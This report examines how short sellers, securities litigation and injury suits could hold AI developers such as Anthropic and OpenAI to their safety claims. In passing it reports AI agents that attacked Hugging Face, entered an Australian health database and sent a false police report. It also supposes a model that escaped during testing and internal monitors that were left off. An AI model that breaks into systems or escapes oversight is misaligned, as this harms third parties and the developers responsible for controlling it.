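The published arguments for betting against AI companies are almost entirely about money. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, declined to buy Anthropic's shares. According to Asianet Newsable, he estimated the company's spending commitments at more than $1 trillion and doubted that its revenue could grow fast enough to cover them. He also expected businesses to switch to smaller models run on their own computers. He said of an SEC investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia that the agency "just doesn't have the resources or ability to do much". An investor who believes this will not expect SEC enforcement to lower a company's share price.

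Chakravorti (2026), in *The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*, based his case on weak demand, expensive data centers and falling prices for using AI models. In Lasn, in *Anthropic Has No Moat*|

One worry is that customers can switch to another model in an afternoon while the company's computing bills stay fixed for years. The analysts quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Valuation Leaves High Bar For Future Growth, Analyst Says* were concerned about the share price, profit margins and insider selling. None of these arguments rests on a broken safety promise.

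Share prices have followed a similar pattern. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors took the error as a sign that Google was falling behind. Chakravorti notes that IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their worst day since 2000, after Anthropic argued that Claude could modernize the old software on which much of IBM's business depends. By contrast, Meta's shares did not fall noticeably in August 2025, when Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.

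Anthropic has been listed for too short a time to provide much evidence. Axios's report on employees' fears about unreleased models appeared on November 24, five days after the company's debut. The shares were already falling, but they had reached a new high by December 3. On November 30 they rose about 16% amid news that training of the company's next top model would be delayed by at least six weeks. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, describes a general recovery in AI shares as the background to the rise and relays an analysis that the delay was not driving the price.

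These are only a few episodes, and other news affected the prices each time. They suggest that investors react strongly when AI news threatens a company's revenue, but none involved a safety violation that was clearly worth shorting.

### Betting against Anthropic

The investor Dan Niles tried to borrow Anthropic shares on the day of the listing and again the next morning, but found none available, according to Asianet Newsable. He thought the shares were too expensive and did not mention safety. A short seller with evidence of a serious violation would have had the same trouble borrowing shares that week.

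Few shares were available because most of the company's owners could not yet sell. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* puts the free float, the part of a company that the public can trade, at 6%. Most of the rest is under lock-ups, agreements that stop existing owners from selling for a set period after a listing. The Tech Portal reports that the lock-ups last up to 180 days for most holders, and up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

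The shortage should ease on December 15, when up to 303 million more shares become available, almost a third as many as the 980 million Anthropic sold in its original offering. SpaceX's experience is also encouraging for short sellers. EquiLend, which tracks share lending, reported that investors had borrowed 18.6 million SpaceX shares shortly after its listing in June and 211.6 million by July 10. An Investing.com headline, *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*, indicates that some investors have since managed to bet against Anthropic.

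They can also bet against the company without borrowing shares themselves. Asianet Newsable's *A New Wave Of Anthropic ETFs Is Coming* describes new funds that rise when Anthropic's shares fall, some by twice as much. These funds suit brief bets better than long investigations because they reset every day. If the shares fall 10% one day and recover fully the next, a fund that moves twice as far in the opposite direction gains 20% and then loses 22%, leaving its owner down almost 7%.

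Index funds could make things harder for short sellers in the coming weeks. Mint reports that Anthropic may join the Nasdaq-100, a list of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 18. Funds that track the list would then have to buy Anthropic's shares regardless of its safety record, which could push up the price. Over a longer period, index funds might help short sellers, who need to borrow shares, because the funds often lend theirs for a fee.

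Even a successful short-selling campaign could not force out Anthropic's managers. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders angered by a damaging report could only sell their shares, not threaten to replace the board as they could at most companies.

The founders have good reason to care about the share price, even though outside shareholders can't outvote them. A lower price would reduce the wealth of the founders and staff, and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases.

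The number of shares sold short will be a poor measure of safety at any of these companies. Investors may bet against Anthropic because of its spending or the coming end of the lock-ups, and against SpaceX because of its rocket business. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious AI safety violation might have little effect on their value.

### What a short seller can and cannot investigate

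A short seller could follow MedSec's example and hire experts to attack a model that anyone can use. Comparing a company's safety framework with its published test results costs even less and might reveal a missing test. Both methods are legal and need no cooperation from the company, but they mostly find flaws that the company can fix quickly.

The violations most likely to damage a company's long-term prospects, such as a hidden loss of control, usually happen inside the company, and trading on what staff reveal can be illegal. Sometimes a victim also has evidence. If OpenAI had been publicly traded in July, an investor who identified its agents as Hugging Face's attackers before OpenAI did would have had valuable information.

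OpenAI is private, however, so it has no publicly traded shares to sell short. It also doesn't have to publish the quarterly accounts and descriptions of risks that short sellers check for contradictions. An investor could instead bet against a listed partner, such as Microsoft or the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which both own large stakes in OpenAI.

Shorting a private developer's publicly traded partner usually earns too little to cover the cost of an investigation. Suppose a partner worth $3 trillion owns a $200 billion stake in the developer, and a scandal cuts the developer's value by 20%. The partner loses $40 billion, or 1.3% of its own value. A $50 million short position would gain about $670,000, which would not cover a $1 million investigation. Ordinary news about the partner's other businesses could easily outweigh the gain.

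Suppliers that depend heavily on one developer would be better targets. Oracle and CoreWeave, for example, have large contracts to provide OpenAI with computing power, so their shares could fall sharply if investors thought OpenAI might be unable to pay. But a safety violation would hurt these suppliers only if it threatened OpenAI's finances. And if the bet succeeded, the suppliers' shareholders would lose money first, though they have no control over how OpenAI tests its models.

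## When can investors sue over a company's safety statements?

Investors who lose money in a safety scandal can sue the company for misleading them, but not merely for being dangerous. Most of these suits are securities class actions.

### What investors have to prove

Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. Suppose a publicly traded AI developer tells the public that it monitors all its internal agents, but its chief executive knows that the monitor is off for a third of them. An investor buys a share for $100. Months later a newspaper reveals the truth, and the price falls to $85.

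The investor must first show that the statement was material and either false or misleading. When a danger is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of an accident that would halve the value of a $2 trillion company is an expected loss of $10 billion, which a reasonable investor would want to know about. A skipped test that risks only a $1 million fine might not be material, even if it puts many people in danger.

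The investor must also prove intent, meaning that the people responsible for the statement knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. If OpenAI had been publicly traded in July, it could have argued in its defense that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the warnings.

Few investors read safety frameworks, so it would be almost impossible to prove that each investor relied on a particular sentence. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements. Under that presumption, anyone who buys at that price relies on the statements indirectly. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement at issue did not affect the price.

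Finally, the lie must have caused the loss. If AI shares overall fell 3% on the day of the newspaper story, about $3 of the $15 drop was unrelated to the monitor, and the investor could recover about $12. If the price doesn't fall when the truth comes out, investors have no case, so these lawsuits miss many of the violations that short sellers ignore.

Rule 10b-5 also covers private companies, but OpenAI's shares have no public market price from which a court could presume that investors relied on the company's statements. Each investor would have to prove what they had read and believed, which makes a class action impractical.

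### The stricter rule for a new listing

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if that document contains a material falsehood, even an innocent one. Investors generally don't need to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on the false statement, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains.

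| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement that affects the share price | The registration statement only |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold while the price was distorted | People who can trace their shares to the offering |
| Intent | Knowledge or recklessness | None needed against the company |
| Silence | Not enough by itself | Enough if the rules required disclosure |
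| Cause of the loss | Investors must prove that the lie caused it | The company must prove that something else did |
| Damages per share | Roughly the amount by which the lie distorted the price | At most the offering price minus the later value |

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false safety claim in its registration statement came to light and the shares fell to $60, the most it could owe under Section 11 would be

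980 million × ($83 − $60) = about $22.5 billion.

The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50. Someone who paid that price could recover only $23 a share under Section 11, because damages exclude anything paid above the offering price. Investors can recover almost nothing under Section 11 while the shares trade well above $83, as they did in early December.

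Investors must also be able to trace their shares to the offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this requirement in a 2023 case against the software company Slack. In March 2026 a federal appeals court used it to throw out a claim against Barclays, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). Investors who bought from Anthropic's underwriters, the banks that sold the offering, can trace their shares easily. But most Anthropic staff could sell some of their shares from the first day, so someone who bought on the exchange may not be able to tell whether their shares came from the offering.

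The rule covers only falsehoods in the registration statement when it took effect, not anything Anthropic says afterwards, and investors have at most three years after the offering to sue. Directors and the banks that underwrote the offering are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks had a reason to check Anthropic's claims before selling its shares.

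Outside review may have made the document more cautious. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's seven drafts and notes that a boast about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" disappeared. The comparison, by a deal lawyer, attributes such cuts to SEC staff, although the staff's comments are not yet public. The edits it describes concern growth rather than safety.

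### Silence, slogans and promises

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder to sue a company for saying nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored heavy fuel oil. A coming United Nations limit on sulfur in ships' fuel threatened that business, but the company had not discussed the limit with investors. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell about 41%.

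The court ruled unanimously that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the information. A half-truth can still violate that part of Rule 10b-5. A listed developer that said nothing about an escaped model would therefore have a good defense. If it announced that its latest model had passed every safety test but left out that the model had escaped during one of them, investors could argue that the announcement was misleading.

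State AI laws make it harder for large developers to stay completely silent by requiring them to publish frameworks and model reports. But a developer can fill those documents with phrases too vague to be false. Courts usually dismiss claims over slogans such as "safety is our priority", which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

Promises about the future also get special protection. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company is generally not liable for a prediction or plan if it identifies the statement as a prediction or plan and adds specific warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

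This exclusion may matter for a promise that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Lawyers could dispute whether his public message was part of the offering. Even without the special protection, breaking a promise is not fraud if the speaker meant it at the time. Investors would also have to show how much time was "necessary", which Amodei left for Anthropic to judge.

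### Needing the evidence before discovery

The 1995 law also requires investors to set out their evidence before they can see the company's files. Their complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading and give facts that make dishonesty at least as likely as an innocent explanation. The company normally asks the judge to dismiss the case, and discovery stops until the judge decides.

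This protects companies from paying to settle a weak suit to avoid an expensive search through their emails. But it is a serious obstacle for investors in a safety case, because the best evidence of what managers knew is usually in those emails. Investors' lawyers have to build the complaint from news reports, public records, former employees and short sellers' research. This probably helps explain why law firms exposed so few of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues.

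Many of these sources are weak for an AI company. California's incident reports are exempt from its public-records law, and staff who talk to investors' lawyers may be breaking confidentiality agreements. Short sellers may also be more cautious now. Cornerstone Research reports that a jury convicted Andrew Left of Citron Research on 13 counts of securities fraud in June 2026.

If a case survives a motion to dismiss, discovery can uncover a lot of information, but the public may not see much of it because most such cases settle. Three securities class actions reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, the first since 2024. In one, the jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

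### Cruise and the two accounts of an accident

A case about self-driving cars shows how an investor lawsuit can survive a motion to dismiss. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The dragging became public after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit.

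Investors sued GM, Cruise and several executives that December, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan let the main claims proceed. According to Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, the judge compared Cruise's public account with the regulatory record and found that the gaps were enough to support allegations that the company had made false statements with the necessary intent. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

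Cruise had also called its cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The judge rejected the claims about "fully driverless" because investors would have taken it to mean only that the car had no safety driver. "Level 4" has a technical definition in an engineering standard, so the judge allowed investors to challenge that claim.

State AI laws will create similar definitions and records. Pao and colleagues give the example of a developer whose official report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the system covers everything customers build. They also cite a new Connecticut law requiring large frontier developers to send directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk. After an accident, investors could use those summaries to argue that the company knew its public statements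 were wrong.

A precise legal term can also protect a developer. An executive who says the company has had no "critical safety incidents" could be telling the truth even after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because that attack may not have met California's definition. Investors might still call the statement a half-truth, but the company could point to the statute's definition.

The Cruise investors had another advantage that investors in an AI company may lack. The motor vehicle regulator publicly suspended Cruise's permit, which revealed the conflict between the two accounts. California issues no such permit to AI developers, so similar contradictions could stay hidden until discovery, a stage the investors' lawsuit might never reach.

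Pao and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, recommend using plain, nontechnical language in public because it is harder to measure against a legal definition. The advice is sensible for a company, but it shows how liability can encourage vagueness. Laws that require specific disclosures therefore help investors as well as regulators.

### Boeing's investors and directors

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. After the first crash, Boeing assured the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC alleged that the company already knew MCAS posed a continuing safety problem. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid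 $1 million to settle the case, both without admitting or denying the findings.

Private investors must prove that they relied on a company's statement and lost money because of it, which the SEC does not have to do. A later case against Boeing shows how hard this is. Shareholders sued after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, alleging that the company had overstated its commitment to safety since the crashes. A judge allowed them to sue as a class, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in July 2026.

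According to Cornerstone Research, the appeals court objected that the investors had not explained how they would calculate how much the alleged falsehoods had inflated Boeing's share price on any given day. Their expert had listed possible methods without choosing one. The case went back to the lower court, so the investors may get another chance.

The same calculation would be difficult for an AI company. If Anthropic had concealed a weakness in its monitoring for a year, an expert would need to estimate what its shares would have been worth each day if investors had known about it. The drop in the share price when they found out would give some indication, but the weakness might have been minor at first and much more serious by the end.

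Boeing's shareholders also brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. Any money recovered goes to the company. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system to oversee the company's central legal and safety risks, and must not deliberately ignore warnings. Bad judgment alone does not make them liable.

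These suits usually fail, but in 2021 a Delaware judge let one against Boeing's directors proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers then agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, and the company promised to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

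The Boeing shareholders could make such specific allegations because Delaware lets investors inspect some company records before they sue, and Boeing had given them hundreds of thousands of pages. In 2025 Delaware narrowed this right, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and materials prepared for directors.

For AI companies, those formal documents could still be revealing because they would include the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires on employees' warnings. If the warnings repeatedly described skipped tests and the board did nothing, shareholders who obtained the reports could argue that the directors had knowingly allowed the company to break the law. A claim over an unregulated danger would be much harder to win, because Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for taking a lawful risk.

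### How far Anthropic's warnings protect it

According to *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026), Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, which cover "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, as well as cyberattacks and blackmail by uncontrolled models. An investor who had read these could hardly claim that Anthropic had presented AI as harmless.

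A warning about future risks does not excuse a false statement about what has already happened. If a company says it tested a model when it didn't, the statement is false however long the company's warnings about the dangers of AI are. A warning can itself mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

Investors have accused two of Anthropic's competitors of concealing known problems with users' data. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data, but did not tell the public. Its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court in California revived the investors' suit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million, far less than 1% of the company's value. The same court let investors sue Facebook, now Meta, for warning that outsiders could misuse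 users' data when the company allegedly knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding it.

Courts do not treat every such warning as misleading. In May 2026, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit against the clothing company Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand when it already had. Cornerstone Research quotes the court's distinction between "ubiquitous risks in the industry" and more specific or event-driven ones. Every clothing company sometimes orders too much, so investors would not have taken the warning to mean that Gap had never done so.

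An escaped model would probably be closer to the Google+ flaw than to unsold clothes. If a developer kept secret an attack by one of its models on another company, then warned that its models "could" do this, it would be at serious risk of liability. Risk warnings offer better protection for everyday failures. Users get past chatbot filters all the time, so a reasonable investor would not read a warning about this as a claim that it had never happened.

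Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that competitive pressure, departures of senior staff or rapid growth could pull the company away from its mission, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the filing. On the day of the listing, however, Amodei said that the company would not bend to business pressure. If Anthropic later weakened its safety policy to keep up with a competitor and investors sued over that pledge, the company would cite the warning in its defense. Courts read a company's statements together, so the warning would make it harder for investors to argue that the pledge misled them.

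Another complaint is that the warnings understate the danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticizes the filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems with controlling AI as ordinary. This would be hard to turn into a lawsuit because the size of the risk is largely a matter of opinion. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still be misleading if it omits important facts about its basis. Investors would therefore need something concrete, such as an undisclosed internal test that contradicted the company's stated view, not just proof that some employees were more worried.

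### Have investors sued over AI safety?

Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research. The 2026 suits involved large companies and accounted for 73% of the market value that all newly sued companies lost when the alleged truth emerged. Seven of the 2026 suits concerned the development of AI products, and most of the rest concerned data centers, chips and other infrastructure.

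Cornerstone Research sorts the cases by type of business, not by whether the company allegedly lied about safety, so its figures can't show how many were safety cases. The category closest to physical safety, self-driving vehicles, had no new suits in the first half of 2026. Insurance Journal (2025) attributed an earlier increase to "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate how much AI they have or what it can do. That suggests safety cases are a small minority.

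No investor appears to have filed a securities suit over a frontier developer's claims about the safety of its AI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes recent cases against leading developers, but states and nonprofit groups brought those cases under other laws.

The absence of investor suits is weak evidence that the developers have told the truth, because OpenAI is private, Anthropic has only just gone public, and an AI safety scandal may not move Alphabet's or Meta's share price enough to support a case.

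### SpaceX and the missing class action

SpaceX has made it much harder for its shareholders to sue. For decades, the SEC effectively stopped companies from going public if their governing documents forced shareholders into arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. The agency dropped this policy in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *IPO Claims Moving From Courtroom To Conference Room*. In June 2026, SpaceX became the first company to include such a requirement in a major listing.

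In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), law professor Mohsen Manesh explains that SpaceX's bylaws send all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court has no power to hear them. Only federal courts can hear Rule 10b-5 claims, so those go to arbitration, while Section 11 claims stay in the Texas court. Shareholders must bring their claims individually in both places.

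For a small investor, this is almost the same as having no claim. Someone who lost $20 on each of 100 shares would have $2,000 at stake, but an expert to calculate the damages might charge hundreds of thousands of dollars. A pension fund that lost $50 million could still afford its own case. But Manesh notes that if shareholders bring more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait, and the result of the first doesn't bind the others.

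SpaceX also requires anyone bringing a derivative suit to own at least 3% of the company. Manesh estimated that this stake would cost about $37 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Very few investors besides Musk could meet this requirement, so even a board that ignored safety warnings, as Boeing's allegedly did, would have little reason to fear such a suit.

Courts may not uphold all of the Texas arrangement. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that it had not faced a significant court test when Manesh discussed it on a podcast in October. Supreme Court rulings strongly support bans on class actions in arbitration, but the separate ban for cases in the Texas court lacks the same support. A Section 11 suit could therefore decide whether SpaceX's investors can sue together.

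Anthropic's shareholders probably can sue as a class. The company is incorporated in Delaware, which in 2025 passed a law intended to stop companies from forcing securities claims into arbitration, though federal arbitration law might override it. Coverage of Anthropic's listing mentions no arbitration clause. The right to sue is particularly valuable here because public shareholders can't outvote the founders.

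### Do shareholders just pay themselves?

Securities class actions recover far more money than the SEC does. *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, puts the 2024 totals at $3.7 billion for class actions and $345 million for the SEC. But critics, including the law professor John Coffee, argue that much of this money comes from shareholders and goes back to shareholders.

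If a company pays $1 billion to people who bought its shares at an inflated price, its current shareholders bear the cost because they own the company. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies will receive money in some cases and lose it in others. Over many years it roughly breaks even before lawyers' fees, which may take a fifth or more of each settlement. Insurance does not remove the cost to shareholders, because companies pay the premiums with shareholders' money.

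The people who made the false statement often pay nothing. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. Insurers could in theory charge careless companies more or insist on better controls. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the insurance business and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered.

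The objection is persuasive against class actions as a way to compensate diversified investors, but it is weaker for a newly listed company with large inside owners. New investors bought roughly 6% of Anthropic, so if the company had to pay them $22.5 billion under Section 11, founders, staff and earlier investors would bear about 94% of the cost. The Korea Times reports that the seven founders own about 10% of the company, so their share would be about $2.3 billion.

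Defenders of these suits also care more about deterrence than compensation. In 1999 the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states made securities fraud suits harder to bring. The accounting researcher Justin Hopkins compared companies there with companies elsewhere and found that misreporting became more common in those states after the ruling. Jared Jennings, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that after an SEC case or class action against one company, others in its industry manipulated their earnings less.

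There is also evidence that the threat of suits makes companies more open. Joel Houston and colleagues studied three legal changes that made suits easier or harder to bring. Companies published fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of a suit fell, and more when it rose. This eases the worry that liability leads companies to keep quiet, although an earnings forecast is much easier to check than a claim about AI safety.

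None of these studies measured whether companies became safer. A manager who fears a lawsuit over earnings can correct the accounts, but a developer that fears one over its monitoring could either improve the monitoring or stop making claims about it. Either response would make investors less likely to be misled, but only better monitoring would protect the public.

The evidence on derivative suits is weaker still. Several studies relied on state laws that required shareholders to ask the board to act before suing on the company's behalf. One, by Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso, found that companies innovated more after these laws passed, which suggested that the threat of suits had been holding them back. But Dain Donelson and colleagues later found that the laws had not meaningfully reduced derivative suits. If so, we can't infer from these studies whether making such suits harder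 would help AI companies innovate or make their directors less careful.

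## What can users, injured people and public-interest groups force into the open by suing?

Investors can sue over a false safety claim only if they lost money on their shares because of it. Users, bereaved families and advocacy groups can sue over other harms, whether or not the company is publicly traded. OpenAI, which is still private, faces dozens of these suits.

### Why class actions suit overcharged subscribers

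In June 2026, users of Claude Max, Anthropic's more expensive subscription, proposed a class action. According to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*, they allege that Anthropic advertised plans with 5 and 20 times the usage of its cheaper subscriptions but provided far less.

A few subscribers can sue on behalf of the rest only if a judge approves. The judge asks whether there are too many people to bring separate cases, whether they share important questions of law or fact, and whether the few who sue have typical claims and will represent the others fairly. If the class wants money, the shared questions usually have to outweigh the individual ones.

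The Claude Max claim fits these requirements fairly well. Everyone on a plan saw much the same promise, and one set of usage records could show whether Anthropic kept it. Suppose 200,000 subscribers each overpaid by $100. None of them would hire a lawyer to recover that amount, but together they would have lost $20 million, enough to pay for a serious case.

Subscribers could bring the same kind of suit over a false safety claim if it affected what they paid. Say a developer has 2 million customers paying $20 a month and falsely tells them that it ran a certain safety test. If they would have paid 5% less had they known the truth, their loss over a year is

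2 million × $20 × 12 × 0.05 = $24 million.

The 5% would be hard to prove, since few people choose a chatbot for its biological weapons testing.

### Why deaths and injuries don't fit

In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos because their exposures, illnesses and medical histories differed too much. Suits over chatbots have the same problem. In February 2026 a California judge grouped 12 cases against OpenAI under one procedure (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The first eight included five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Each family has to prove what ChatGPT wrote, how it affected their relative and that the death would not have happened anyway.

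Lawsuits over the same incident can raise different questions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's case as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026 because whether the model encouraged violence against others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm.

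The 12 coordinated cases differ from a class action because each family keeps its own claim and can have its own trial. One judge manages the preparation for trial, so the lawyers can share OpenAI's documents instead of requesting them 12 times. OpenAI supported this arrangement, but two plaintiffs opposed it. One possible reason is that the order paused most of the work, including any motion to make OpenAI hand over documents, until a new judge took charge.

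People with large claims often prefer to stay out of a class. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. The journalist John Carreyrou and three other writers sued separately. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*, they argued that $3,000 was only 2% of the $150,000 a jury could award.

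### Where the injury cases stand

Injured users have a big advantage over investors because they often already hold the best evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT and could quote them in their complaint. OpenAI denies responsibility and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of the chatbot. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for his death or for those in other families' lawsuits, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

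What plaintiffs must prove depends partly on whether a chatbot is legally a product. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims' families and survivors revised their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

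The closest thing to a precedent is a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let her main claims proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether that ruling established that the chatbot was a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and only at an early stage of the case. The case settled before any court reached the merits. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and bankruptcy normally pauses suits against a company.

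Other cases concern what OpenAI's staff knew. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for gun violence eight months earlier, and the company had closed the account without telling the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that seven families sued in April and that people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September. The newer complaints allege that OpenAI's safety investigators wanted to alert the police and that its public relations and policy team overruled them. OpenAI called this false and said the executive the plaintiffs blame had no part in the decision.

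Emails from June 2025 would probably show who is right. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven cases so that the families can sue in British Columbia. They would be able to question OpenAI's staff less before trial there, and their damages for pain and suffering would be capped.

### How to sue when the safety laws don't allow it

Private people can't bring penalty cases under the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, but they can sue under older, more general laws. An injured person can sue for negligence, and in California a court may presume that a company was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent that kind of injury. Four of the coordinated ChatGPT cases make this argument using a criminal law against encouraging suicide. The victim of a cyberattack by an AI agent might try the same argument with SB 53.

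Plaintiffs could also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts let them base an "unlawful" claim on another law that they couldn't enforce directly. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court let a private group sue a supermarket chain this way for selling cigarettes to minors, although only prosecutors could enforce the criminal law involved. SB 53 doesn't clearly rule out a similar claim for a court order, but no court has yet decided whether one is allowed.

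Voters narrowed this law in 2004, after some lawyers had used it to extract settlements from small businesses. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the practice. Hugging Face would have little trouble showing a loss, because it had to repair its systems after the July attack. Private plaintiffs can ask for a court order or their money back, but not for damages. An injured person can add a claim under this law to others. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines one with claims of negligence and product liability.

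### The two suits of November 2026

The two main suits over AI agents acting on their own both rely on the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofit Public Citizen and three other groups filed the first. The opening pages of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describe agents that gained access to an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders on the danger of extinction. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* describes the order the groups want. Details of the other suit, California's, come from IBTimes UK and from Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

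| | Nonprofits' suit, November 12 | California's suit, November 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | OpenAI's foundation and its main company |
| Right to sue | The groups must have lost money or property; they say they had to divert resources from other work | The attorney general can sue for the public without having lost anything |
| Legal theory | Developing these models endangers public health and interferes with other people's computers, which makes it a public nuisance and an unfair practice | Unsafe testing is a public nuisance; OpenAI also misled the public and let agents enter other people's systems |
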